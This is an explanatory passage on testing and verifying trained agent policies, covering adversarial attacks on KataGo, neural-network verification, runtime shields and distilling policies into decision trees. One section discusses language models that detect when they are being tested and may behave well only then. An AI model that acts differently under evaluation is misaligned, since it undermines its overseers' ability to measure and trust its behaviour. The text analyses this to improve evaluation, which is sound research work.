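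A partial remedy is metamorphic testing, which compares pairs of runs. The modeller only has to say how two runs should differ, not what a correct run looks like. If the coin moves, the agent's destination should move with it. If the program deletes the predator, prey that were hiding should come out. A fuzzer could search thousands of starting conditions for pairs that break such a rule. The modeller still has to think of the rule, but the rule for the prey takes only one sentence to state and tests the intention directly.

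### Trained opponents in Go

A test program can be a learning agent rewarded for making another agent fail. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained such an agent against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go. The agent learned to get KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group and then captured the whole ring, apparently because KataGo misjudges how safe such rings are. It won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, although about 64 are enough for superhuman play. One of the researchers learned the strategy and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

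In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied three defences. KataGo's developer had already adopted the first by adding positions with such rings to its training. The new version never lost to the original opponent, but another opponent using a variation on the ring won 65% of games at 4,096 search steps. When KataGo searched 16 times as much, that opponent's win rate fell to 27%, according to *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the research. A third opponent used a completely different trick that made KataGo give away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games at 512 steps, after training with 6% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

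For the second defence, they alternated between training the opponent and training KataGo for nine rounds. The final KataGo could usually beat all the earlier opponents, but the last opponent still won 42% of games when KataGo used 65,536 search steps. A newly trained opponent won 81% at 512 steps, using less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program. More search helped against this opponent, whose win rate dropped to 4% at 4,096 steps, according to the project's web page *Iterated adversarial training*. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer. The resulting program played at a professional level but was still vulnerable to rings.

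KataGo's average strength was therefore no evidence against a systematic weakness that amateurs can learn to avoid. Tseng and colleagues suspect that its training caused the weakness, since a program that learns by playing itself only meets opponents that share it. Ordinary games would also be unlikely to expose it, because most opponents don't try to build these rings. Go is also easy to test, because a tester can run as many games as the computer allows and always knows who won.

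The prey have only faced a predator with two fixed rules, which may be all the model needs. But if the modeller later lets the predator learn, it could find weaknesses in the prey that testing with the fixed-rule predator would not have shown.

Retraining an agent on the failures that a search finds can also give misleading results. Kang and colleagues retrained the BipedalWalker agent on crashes from QDFuzz, after which QDFuzz found 42% fewer crashes, but MDPFuzz found 31% more and random testing 15% more. Retraining on crashes from SeqDivFuzz worked better, reducing the number that every method found. The agent still failed in 1.6% of a fixed set of random tests, though, and most of those failures seem to have been in situations it had previously handled. A modeller who retrains an agent should therefore repeat the old tests and use at least one method that was not used in the retraining.

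### When a language model recognises the test

Developers test language models with the same loop. The starting state is a prompt or a simulated workplace, and the oracle is often another language model. Testing is harder because the model may detect that it is being tested. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 with a system card, a published report on the model's safety tests. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, quotes the system card's finding that the model showed more signs of detecting when it was in a test.

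The rule that n clean runs limit the failure rate to about 3/n assumes that a model behaves the same in tests as in use. A model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it, but suppose one recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Then only 300 of 3,000 clean tests reveal anything about its ordinary behaviour, and the limit rises from 0.1% to 1%. If nobody knows how many tests the model recognised, the clean results alone don't set any limit.

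A failure is still informative, since the model misbehaved even though it may have detected that it was being tested. Improvements are harder to interpret, because a new version that misbehaves in half as many tests may be better behaved or may be better at detecting tests.

Agent-based modellers have an advantage here. They usually test the prey in the same simulation that produces their results, so nothing in the prey's observations distinguishes a test from ordinary use.

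## Proving properties of a trained policy

Formal verification analyses the policy's network mathematically, so it covers every situation in a specified set, even an infinite one. Testing is limited to the situations that somebody runs, even when a program chooses them cleverly.

### What a verifier receives and returns

A *verifier* is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. For the prey, the inputs could be all sensor readings that show a predator directly ahead, and the forbidden outputs could be those that make moving forward the most probable action. The verifier may return a proof that no input in the set produces a forbidden output, or a counterexample, which is an input that does. It may also fail to return an answer because it runs out of time or its calculations are too imprecise.

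Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a proof is much harder to check. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain how an annual contest between verifiers deals with this. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, no answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. If two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample.

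Rounding errors complicate even this check, because different programs can compute slightly different outputs from the same input. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the specified limits. In principle, one verifier could then prove a property while another refuted it, and the organisers would have to accept both answers. The 2026 rules require the input to stay exactly within the limits.

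Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, distinguish three things a modeller may want to know:

- *Single decision*: can the policy choose a forbidden action in any of these states?
- *Whole trajectory*: can the policy ever reach an unsafe state if it starts from any of these states?
- *Unsafe region*: in which states does the policy choose a forbidden action?

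Tools for checking single decisions are the most mature, partly because they need only the network and no model of its environment.

### Bounds on a tiny network

Suppose a prey agent's network has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden units, h1 and h2. Each hidden unit applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The network computes a safety margin m, the score for turning away minus the score for moving forward:

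h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

m = h1 − h2 + 0.35

The modeller wants to prove that m is positive, which makes the agent turn away, whenever x1 is between 0.8 and 1.0 and x2 is between −0.1 and 0.1.

The simplest method is to work out the range of each quantity in turn. The sum x1 + x2 is between 0.7 and 1.1, and so is the difference x1 − x2. Both are positive, so h1 and h2 also lie between 0.7 and 1.1. The margin is then at least 0.7 − 1.1 + 0.35 = −0.05 and at most 1.1 − 0.7 + 0.35 = 0.75. Since this range includes negative numbers, the verifier can't prove that the agent turns away, but it hasn't found a counterexample either.

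In fact the agent is safe. The lower bound combines the smallest h1 with the largest h2, which would require x1 to be 0.8 and 1.0 at the same time. The verifier can reduce this error by splitting the range of x1 at 0.9 and treating each half separately:

| Range of x1 | Range of h1 and of h2 | Lower bound on m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.7 − 1.0 + 0.35 = 0.05 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.1 | 0.8 − 1.1 + 0.35 = 0.05 |

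The margin is positive in both halves, which proves the property for the whole set. Splitting x2 at 0 would not have been enough to prove it, because the lower bound on the margin would still be −0.05 for negative x2. Verifiers therefore need good rules for choosing what to split.

They can also track formulas instead of ranges. Both hidden units are always positive here, so m = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) + 0.35 = 2x2 + 0.35, which is at least 0.15. The winner of the 2026 contest, α,β-CROWN, uses a similar method. If a unit's total could be positive or negative, the verifier encloses its output between two straight lines, which introduces some error. It can remove this error by splitting the problem into one case for each sign.

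Splitting the input ranges becomes impractical when a network has many inputs. *PREMAP* (2024), which describes a verification tool of the same name, notes that halving the range of each of d inputs produces 2ᵈ boxes. Fifty sensor readings would produce more than a quadrillion. Tools for networks with many inputs therefore usually split on hidden units instead.

### Why exact checking is hard

When each ReLU unit is fixed as either on (passing a positive number) or off, the network is a linear formula, which is easy to check. But a network with 256 ReLU units, the same number of hidden units as in the prey's network, could have up to 2²⁵⁶ on-off patterns. That number alone doesn't prove the problem is hard, since there might be a method that avoids checking every pattern.

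Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that a fast method for proving properties of every network is very unlikely to exist, by turning a hard problem called 3-SAT into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. Nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly, and such a method would also quickly solve a huge range of other problems that people believe are hard.

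To build the network, represent true as 1 and false as 0, and replace "not C" with 1 − C. If q1, q2 and q3 are the values of the three terms in a clause, part of the network computes:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

If all three terms are false, y is 1 − 1 = 0. If at least one is true, the ReLU returns 0 and y is 1. The network adds up the y values for all n clauses, and the total can reach n only if a single choice of values satisfies every clause. Additional units force the inputs to be close to 0 or 1. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the total can reach n could also solve 3-SAT quickly, so exact checking is *NP-hard*.

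The result concerns the worst case, and real networks are often easier to verify. Katz and colleagues' verifier, Reluplex, checked networks with 300 ReLU units and needed at most 69 nested splits on average, because fixing some units usually settled many others.

Counting the unsafe inputs is harder still, because a search for one violation can stop as soon as it succeeds, but a count has to account for every input. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) point out that each solution of the 3-SAT problem corresponds to exactly one violating input, if inputs have limited precision. Counting the violations would therefore count the solutions, which makes the problem *#P-hard*.

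Their exact method uses an ordinary verifier to check whether a region contains any unsafe inputs and any safe ones. If it contains both, the program halves the region and repeats the checks on each part. Adding up the wholly unsafe parts gives the *violation rate*, the share of the region in which the network breaks the property. For networks with two hidden layers of 32 units, the exact method took three to four hours with two inputs and did not finish within 24 hours with five. A randomised version took about two hours with five inputs and, in one case, put the violation rate between 8.4% and 13.2% with at least 99% confidence.

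This rate can differ from the probability of failure because it counts all inputs equally. If 3% of the input space is unsafe, prey that flee early may almost never meet those inputs, while prey that tend to get cornered could meet them in most of their encounters with the predator.

### The aircraft that turned back

The best-known test case for verifiers is ACAS Xu, a system that tells a drone how to avoid other aircraft. Its developers calculated the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. To save space, researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table, which together needed less than 3 megabytes. The networks have the same form as policies learned by trial and error, though they weren't trained that way. Each network takes five numbers describing the aircraft's positions and speeds, and scores five possible instructions: no change, or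 a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties in 2017. They proved that 42 of the networks never give the drone an all-clear in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. They also proved a property about distant, slower aircraft for 41 networks, which took about 110 hours of computing in total, but Reluplex ran out of time on the other four. For one network, Reluplex found an input where the output contradicted the original table. Reluplex used rounded numbers in its calculations, so the proofs weren't completely guaranteed to be correct.

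One of the ten properties required that "no change" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks for which Reluplex reached an answer. The researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous instruction, so the requirement was not really needed.

All of these properties concern single decisions, but ACAS Xu is meant to prevent collisions over a whole encounter. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that it does. They made generous assumptions: perfect sensors, immediate obedience to every instruction, and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed.

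They first rounded the positions, speeds and angles to a grid, so that the network faced only a finite number of situations. Starting from every possible near-collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other, they worked backwards one second at a time to find the situations that could lead to it. If this search reached a valid starting point, they ran the original network from there without rounding.

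Bak and Tran usually needed less than a minute to find a near-collision that the original networks allowed. In one near-collision, the drone was already moving away from the other aircraft's path when the system turned it back. They did prove that the rounded version was safe if the drone flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. At 964 feet per second, just below that range, they found another near-collision that the original networks allowed.

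They also compared working backwards from failures with random simulation. When the aircraft were at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced about 17 near-collisions on average. When the altitude difference was changing, the average was 0.07, so most batches of that size would have contained none. The developers had used 1.5 million simulations in their own evaluation. These results are strong evidence for working backwards when failures are rare and the system has few enough inputs.

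### Mapping a region instead of finding one failure

A counterexample is a single point, and a modeller who wants to fix a policy would rather know the whole region where it goes wrong. The 2026 survey compares tools for this, using experiments from Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*. VCAS is another aircraft-avoidance system, and Dubins Rejoin is a harder flight-control task with a network trained by reinforcement learning:

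| Method | VCAS: region covered | VCAS: time | Dubins Rejoin: region covered | Dubins Rejoin: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 6,352 s | Network too large | – |
| PREMAP | 90.8% | 12.8 s | 78.7% | 656 s |
| ε-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.65 s | 85.0% | 260 s |
| RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.3 s | 90.1% | 66 s |

On VCAS, PREMAP is about 500 times faster than the exact method, and the two statistical tools, ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe, are roughly 10,000 and 20,000 times faster. These three tools stopped when they reached the 90% coverage target the researchers had set, so their similar coverage figures are little evidence of their quality. Marzari and colleagues' survey also describes the region as unsafe, but the original experiment mapped the inputs for which the network gives the first of nine instructions the highest score, and that instruction may be safe. The figures therefore measure how quickly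 the tools can map a region, not how much of any policy is unsafe.

PREMAP guarantees that every input in its map produces the chosen output. ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe give only a statistical guarantee. RF-ProVe runs the network on random inputs, uses decision trees to find boxes where every sampled input produces the chosen output, and then samples each promising box again. The number of samples comes from the formula for limiting a failure rate after a series of tests without a failure. To be 99.9% confident that at least 99.5% of a box is correct, RF-ProVe needs about 1,379 samples that all produce the chosen output. Its result is closer to a systematic test than a proof, because up to 0.5% of an accepted box could still produce a different output.

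The maps in the table also leave out part of the region, about 10% of it on VCAS. This does little harm if the region contains good behaviour, because the modeller can rely on everything inside the map. But if it contains dangerous behaviour, an agent could avoid every mapped state and still enter the missing 10%. The modeller then needs a map that covers the whole region, even if it is slightly too large. *PREMAP* can produce this kind too, and on VCAS it took about one second to enclose the whole region in a map roughly 4% too large.

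### Following a policy over time

Verifying a whole trajectory requires a model of the environment as well as the policy, because each action changes what the agent observes next. A common method starts with a region containing all possible starting states, calculates a region that must contain every state reachable one step later, and repeats this for a chosen number of steps. If none of these regions contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe for that many steps.

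Verifying behaviour over many steps is difficult because errors accumulate. Suppose an agent is p metres from the middle of a corridor, and its policy always moves it halfway back, by −0.5p. An agent that starts within 1 metre of the middle will be within 0.5 metres after one step and within a millimetre after ten. But a verifier that uses simple ranges adds a movement between −0.5 and 0.5 to a position between −1 and 1, and gets a new position between −1.5 and 1.5. It ignores that the movement depends on the position, which is the same mistake as in the tiny network. The range grows by half at every step, and after ten steps it extends to 58 metres on either side. Tracking formulas instead of ranges would solve this example exactly, but with a real network and a complicated environment some error usually remains at each step.

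Modellers can state more complicated requirements in *temporal logic*, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. One such requirement is "always, if the predator sees a prey agent, that agent eventually gets out of view". The verifier translates the requirement into an automaton, a simple machine that tracks which parts have not yet been met. It then has to consider every combination of environment state and automaton state, and this combined system can be exponentially larger than the original.

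*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) found that most work on verifying networks covered single decisions. The methods it reviews for whole runs often need a formal model of the environment. One also requires the tester to supply the conditions for grouping similar states. Another, statistical model checking, runs the policy repeatedly in the model and estimates how often it meets the requirement, so it has the same limits as other testing.

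These verifiers can't analyse a game engine's physics code, even when agent-based modellers have built the environment themselves. To verify the prey's behaviour over time, Olmez and colleagues would have to write a simpler model of the floor, the barriers and every move the roaming predator might make. The proof would apply to that model, so they would also have to show that the model allowed for everything that can happen in the simulation.

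### Certificates and shields

A *barrier certificate* is a function that can prove an agent safe without following its trajectories step by step. It gives each state a number, which is negative for every unsafe state and at least 0 for every permitted starting state. If no step can take the agent from a number of at least 0 to a negative one, the agent can never become unsafe. In the corridor, the function 1 − |p| works for an agent that must stay within 1 metre of the middle, since each move reduces |p|. Checking one step proves safety for any number of steps, whereas the simple ranges failed after the first step.

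For complicated environments, researchers often train another network as the certificate and must then verify it too. Related functions called Lyapunov functions can show that an agent settles into a desired state.

Modellers can also use a certificate to override the policy. A *runtime shield* similarly checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces any that would be unsafe. According to Marzari and colleagues' survey, shields have worked mainly in small environments with a limited number of distinct states.

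Overriding an agent's actions makes it safer but gives no evidence about what it learned. If a shield turned prey away whenever they were about to approach the predator, the prey would never approach it in recordings, even if the network had learned nothing about predators. The avoidance would come from a condition-action rule the modeller wrote. This may be acceptable for a drone, but not for a study of whether prey learn to avoid predators.

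### Where verification is still weak

Ladner and colleagues still describe the verification of neural networks as an open problem, and policies trained by reinforcement learning add difficulties of their own, such as memory. An agent with a recurrent network carries a summary of earlier observations from step to step, and its next action depends on that summary. The verifier therefore has to determine which summaries are possible. If it includes some that no real history could produce, it may report failures that can never happen. One tool that Mazouni and colleagues review avoids this by writing out the network's steps one after another, but it handles only a limited number of steps and works only when the environment has a linear description.

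Agents that each behave correctly alone can also fail together. Two cars whose policies provably steer away from oncoming cars will still collide on a narrow road if one steers to its left and the other to its right. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini propose checking each agent in a cooperative team separately, but leave open when this guarantees the team's safety.

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, are hard to verify because their calculations, unlike those of ReLU networks, don't break down into linear pieces, and because their inputs vary in length. α,β-CROWN accepts transformers, but the survey reports that existing methods scale poorly to them. A language model's inputs are also hard to specify. A modeller can write "sensor reading between 0.8 and 1.0", but no such range describes every prompt that might lead the model to blackmail someone.

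Whole-trajectory verification has no standard benchmarks, so it is hard to tell which methods work best. The survey's comparison covers only single decisions and regions, and only plain ReLU networks. Some researchers instead verify a decision tree that imitates the network, but the proof then applies to the tree, not the network.

### Stating what to prove

Verification needs a written property, just as automated testing needs a test oracle, and its exact wording matters. The property suggested earlier for the prey was that moving forward should not be the most probable action when a predator is directly ahead. A policy could satisfy this with probabilities of 35% for turning left, 35% for turning right and 30% for moving forward. If the program picks actions according to these probabilities, the prey would still move towards the predator in about 30% of such steps. A stricter property could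 limit the probability of moving forward to 1%.

The modeller also has to specify which sensor readings mean "predator directly ahead". If the set is too narrow, the proof will not cover some real encounters, and if it is too broad, the verifier may return combinations of readings that the simulation could never produce. Hiding is harder to specify than avoidance, because it depends on where the prey agent goes over several steps and on whether it would have gone there without the predator.

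A proof also covers only the stated property. Even if someone proved that the CoinRun agent never runs into an enemy, the agent would still run past the coin. A verifier could expose that failure if the modeller specified that the agent must turn back when the coin is behind it. But a modeller who had thought of that situation could have included it in the training levels.

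## Translating a learned policy into readable rules

Verification can only check properties that the modeller has thought of, but translating a learned policy into condition-action rules could also reveal behaviour that nobody had thought to look for. The usual approach is to fit a *surrogate policy*, a simpler, readable policy that imitates the learned one. The surrogate is often a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. Each path from the first test to an end point, or *leaf*, is one condition-action rule.

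### From a table to a tree

Simulation modellers had a method of this kind ten years before Olmez and colleagues published their paper, though it was for designing agents, not validating them. Junges and Klügl (2012) call it MABLe (Modeling Agent Behavior by Learning) in *How to Design Agent-Based Simulation Models Using Agent Learning*. In the first six of its ten steps, the modeller separates the agents from their environment, describes the environment, chooses the agents' actions, sensors and learning method, and writes a reward function. The next two steps are programming. The agents then learn in the simulation while the modeller looks for odd results caused by a badly designed environment or reward. Finally, the modeller reads what the agents have learned and uses it as a draft of the finished model.

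The agents learn a Q-table, which holds an estimated value for each action in each situation. To turn it into a decision tree, the program first discards situation-action pairs that the agents have rarely tried. For each remaining situation, it keeps the action with the highest value, as long as that value is positive. It then passes these pairs to C4.5, a standard algorithm that builds a tree by repeatedly choosing the test that best separates the actions.

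Junges and Klügl tried this on pedestrians leaving a room with columns in it. Each pedestrian could detect obstacles in five directions, but couldn't tell a column from another person. The pedestrians chose moves relative to the direction of the exit, so they mainly had to learn to avoid collisions. They gained points for reaching the exit and getting closer to it, and lost points for collisions.

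One agent's tree had four leaves when the reward function put more weight on avoiding collisions, and three when it put more weight on leaving quickly. Each leaf has a percentage:

| Action at the leaf | More weight on collisions | More weight on leaving quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Move diagonally left | 100% | 100% |
| Move left | 75% | No such leaf |
| Move straight | 72.73% | 88.89% |
| Move diagonally right | 60% | 100% |

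Each percentage is presumably the share of the selected pairs at a leaf that have the leaf's action. If so, the tree differs from the Q-table in two out of five situations at the 60% leaf. The leaves also seem to hold very few pairs, since 72.73% is 8 out of 11 and 88.89% is 8 out of 9. Common and rare situations count equally, so the tree could be wrong much more or less often in use.

The trees were still useful because, as Junges and Klügl point out, they differed in ways that the performance scores didn't show. They showed that agents with the higher collision penalty kept further from obstacles, while the others took shorter paths close to them. A modeller could compare prey in the same way to see whether a larger penalty for captures makes them hide or just forage near the walls.

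The method fails if learning doesn't converge. Several actions then have similar values in the same situation, and the best one keeps changing, so the tree has no clear choice to represent. Learning can easily fail to converge when several agents learn at once. In an earlier version of the experiment, one tree sometimes sent the agent towards an obstacle it had just detected, because similar situations in the table had different best actions. Each agent also learned its own table and got its own tree. Junges and Klügl suggest that differences between the trees can help the modeller find faults in the sensors or the environment.

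The tree was meant to inspire rules that the modeller would develop further. If those rules go into the finished simulation, it hardly matters how closely they match the Q-table, because the modeller can inspect the rules that the simulation runs. The tree's accuracy matters far more if the learned policy stays in the simulation and the tree is used only to explain it.

### Copying a network

MABLe needs a table, but the prey's sensors return too many different readings to fit in one. A modeller can instead record what the network does and fit a decision tree to the recordings. But when the tree controls the prey, any mistake it makes changes the inputs it receives next.

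If a network keeps a car in the middle of its lane, the recordings will contain almost no examples of a car near the kerb. A tree that makes a small error and drifts towards the kerb therefore has almost no data on how to steer back. If the tree made such an error in one step out of a thousand and never recovered, it would spend about 19 steps of a 200-step run off course on average, compared with 0.2 steps if it always recovered after one step.

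VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018, addresses this by collecting corrections from the network:

1. Run the network, and record each state and the action it chooses.
2. Fit a tree to the recordings.
3. Run the tree, and record the states it reaches.
4. Find out what the network would do in those states, and add the answers to the data.
5. Fit a new tree to all the data, and repeat from step 3.
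6. Test the resulting trees and keep the best one.

If the first tree drifts towards the kerb, the second learns from examples of how the network would steer back. This loop comes from an earlier method called DAgger. VIPER also gives more weight to states where a bad choice would do more harm, which it measures by the same gap between Q-values that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose video clips. In the earlier prey example, a state with a predator directly ahead would count nine times as much as one on an empty stretch of floor.

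A tree isn't always the most readable format, because each test usually concerns only one input. The earlier policy that always moves an agent halfway back to the middle of a corridor can be written as a one-line formula. A tree with a fixed movement at each leaf would need 50 leaves to stay within a centimetre of the right movement for every position up to a metre from the middle.

Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning (PIRL) searches for short programs instead. Verma, Murali and colleagues introduced it in 2018 and tested it on a simulated racing car. The modeller first supplies a template, such as "if this condition holds, steer by this formula, otherwise by that one". The search starts with one program that fits the template, generates similar ones, adjusts the numbers in each, and keeps the program whose actions are closest to the network's. Like VIPER, it also compares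 the program with the network in situations that the program reaches. It stops when the program no longer improves. The template makes the result readable but limits which behaviours the search can find.

Neither method removes the ambiguity that causes goal misgeneralisation. In the corridor with the coin always in cell 5, a network might by luck have learned to head for the coin wherever it is. The recordings would contain only four situations, all with the action "right", so the tree would have a single leaf, "go right". VIPER wouldn't correct this, because running that tree leads to the same four situations, and the network also goes right in each of them. The modeller would wrongly conclude that the network ignores the coin.

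The modeller can fix this by putting the coin in the other cells and recording what the network does there. This adds only 16 situations and requires no rewards or retraining. In larger environments the modeller has to choose which unfamiliar situations to include, and the tree can't be relied on to describe the network's behaviour in any others.

### What fidelity leaves out

Researchers usually judge a surrogate policy by its *fidelity*, the share of states in which it chooses the same action as the original:

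fidelity = (number of states with the same action) / (number of states compared)

A tree's fidelity, the share of states in which it chooses the same action as the network, depends heavily on which states the researcher compares. Suppose a prey agent sees the predator in 2% of its steps. A tree that copied its foraging perfectly but ignored the predator would have a fidelity of at least 98%, even though it had lost the behaviour the researcher wanted to study. Rare states therefore need a separate score. VIPER's weighting helps when fitting the tree, but only if the network has learned that predators matter. For example, counting the predator steps nine times would raise their share of the total weight from 2% to about 16%.

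Fidelity also means little when the original policy hardly varies. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) fitted trees and other readable models to game-playing agents. One Ms. Pac-Man agent took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so a tree with a single leaf matched it perfectly. A modeller should always compare a tree's fidelity with that of a rule that just repeats the most common action.

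Higher fidelity doesn't guarantee better performance either. For one spacecraft-landing agent, the ReShap tree agreed with the network in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of its return. A logistic regression, which scores each action by a weighted sum of the inputs, agreed in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4%. The original was one of the weaker agents, so doubling its return may not have been hard. Qian and colleagues treat return as the main measure and fidelity as secondary. This makes sense if the surrogate will replace the network, but a surrogate that performs twice as well as the original describes it poorly.

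### A readable controller for a power grid

Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) show what a surrogate can do as a replacement in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*. They used PPO to train a neural network to prevent overloads in a simulated grid with 14 substations. The network did this by switching connections, and had 219 actions to choose from. They then recorded the network's choices in states where at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit.

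From these recordings they built a tree with 100 leaves and a random forest, which combines the predictions of 100 larger trees. The forest had 190,628 nodes in total, far too many to read. They tested each controller on 100 new runs of up to three weeks of simulated time:

| Controller | Agreement with the network | Mean reward | Runs that lasted three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | – | 1,821 | 3 |
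| Network | – | 4,530 | 37 |
| Tree | 78.3% | 5,584 | 59 |
| Forest | 63.3% | 5,581 | 59 |

Both surrogates did better than the network they imitated, even without VIPER's corrections. Their fidelity differed by 15 percentage points, but they performed almost identically, so many of their disagreements with the network must have been harmless.

Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network lost some performance because it chose actions at random according to its probabilities, whereas the tree always makes the same choice in the same state. They could check this by rerunning the network and always taking its most probable action. If it then lasted as long as the tree, the improvement would have come from removing the randomness rather than from the tree's rules.

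The decision tree's main rule is easy to find. The tree first tests how parts of the grid are connected, and a single branch with one switching action covers 89.6% of the samples. But this rule doesn't explain the neural network's decisions. Dmitruka and Freivalds measured how much each input affected the decisions and found that the network relied mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree relied mainly on the connections.

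This may be because the connections partly reflect the network's earlier actions. The tree may be able to predict the network's next action from those actions, without using the loads that prompted them. If so, an engineer who read the tree to learn what the network responds to would be misled, even where the tree and the network choose the same action.

When the tree is used as a controller, its rules might fail if the same connections occur with very different loads. In one run, it briefly let a line exceed 120% of its limit. Dmitruka and Freivalds recommend adding independent safety checks before anyone uses the tree on a real grid.

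### Trees for a machine to check

Some surrogates are too large for anyone to read, but a program can still analyse them. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, studied five simulated drones that exchange messages while trying to capture three targets on a grid within 200 steps. They fitted a decision tree to each drone's network. The trees agreed with the networks in 78.2% of states when given only the raw observations, and in 97.9% when also given inputs such as the distance to the nearest target and details of the messages.

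Each tree had about 1,800 tests. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that people read only small extracts of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to likely collisions. For the main check, they translated the trees into the language of PRISM, a *model checker* that calculates the probability of an event in a model with random elements.

If disagreements were independent, the chance that a tree and its network would agree throughout a 200-step run would be:

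0.979²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.014

This is only 1.4%, and on average there would be 4.2 disagreements per run. Neither these disagreements nor the agreement in 97.9% of states shows whether the outcomes would be similar. A drone that passes an obstacle on the left instead of the right may still reach the target, but a single wrong move can cause a collision.

The disagreements weren't spread evenly either. About 68% happened when a drone had at least three others within communication range, and only 7% when another drone was within two cells. If they also cluster in particular runs, more than 1.4% of runs will have no disagreements. The calculation also assumes that the same kinds of state occur under the tree as under the network, which may stop being true after the first disagreement.

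Farooq and Iqbal give a worst-case bound that doesn't assume independence. It adds the expected number of disagreements to the trees' collision probability, as if every disagreement could cause a collision. The bound comes to about 4.2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. They therefore ran the original networks 10,000 times. The networks collided in 0.2% of runs, compared with PRISM's figure of 0.3% for the trees, and captured all the targets in 48.2% of runs, compared with 43.8% for the trees. So the evidence that the trees' results apply to the networks comes from testing, and the test runs measure the networks' collision rate more directly than the trees do.

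The drones satisfied 16 of the 18 properties checked with PRISM, including all five concerning safety. One of the two failed properties required at least a 50% probability of capturing all the targets within 200 steps, but the probability was 43.8%. Yet the drones satisfied another property that required at least a 70% probability of capturing at least three targets. There are only three targets and every run ends by step 200, so the two properties seem to describe the same event, which can't have both probabilities. At least one property probably doesn't match its description.

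The safety result also depends on estimates of how neighbouring drones behave. PRISM analyses the drones in pairs, and Farooq and Iqbal sum the collision probabilities. With seven drones there are 21 pairs, and they calculate that errors in the behaviour estimates could add as much as 1.68 percentage points to the total. They say the total would still be well below the 1% limit, which is wrong because the errors alone could exceed that limit.

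### Making the tree smaller

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) remove parts of large trees to make them readable and check whether the agent still earns enough reward. The simplest step merges two neighbouring leaves that have the same action, which doesn't change the agent's behaviour. Their main method then counts how often the agent uses each node, removes a batch of the least-used ones, and runs the tree again. If the reward falls too far, the program restores the batch and tries removing smaller parts of it. It records the changes so a modeller can see what each one did.

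The check is needed because, as Ringer and Tokic note, some nodes that an agent rarely uses are crucial to its reward. But it only prevents a loss of reward. In the simulation by Olmez and colleagues, the prey with the highest score had never trained with a predator. If a tree fitted to other prey had a branch for hiding, the program might remove that branch and record a higher reward.

Pruning worked well on simple tasks. The Cart Pole tree went from eight leaves to six without losing performance. Results were more erratic for a spacecraft with continuously adjustable engines, where the average return was 236.5 with 1,024 leaves, 137.9 with 116 and 206.4 with 32. The standard deviation across runs ranged from 91 to 164, so the apparent recovery at 32 leaves may be partly chance. A modeller who picks the best-looking tree from a long series like this should test it again on new runs.

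### Whether people can use the rules

A small tree is readable only if people understand its conditions. In ReShap's tree for the spacecraft game, one path tests the vertical speed and rotation, then fires the main engine. An engineer can easily judge whether that makes sense. For ReShap's Ms. Pac-Man tree, a neural network first reduces the screen to 16 unnamed numbers. One path selects action 7 if feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. Qian and colleagues had a language model explain this path, but its explanation mostly repeated which numbers were above or below their thresholds.

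They also cut the displayed trees to a depth of three to make them legible, but measured fidelity and return with the full trees. The good scores therefore don't apply to the versions that people can read.

In two studies, people looked at four situations from Ms. Pac-Man and worked out which action such a tree would choose. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, recruited 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, and the ReShap study had 50 participants. The researchers recorded the accuracy and speed of the answers and asked participants how much they trusted the tree.

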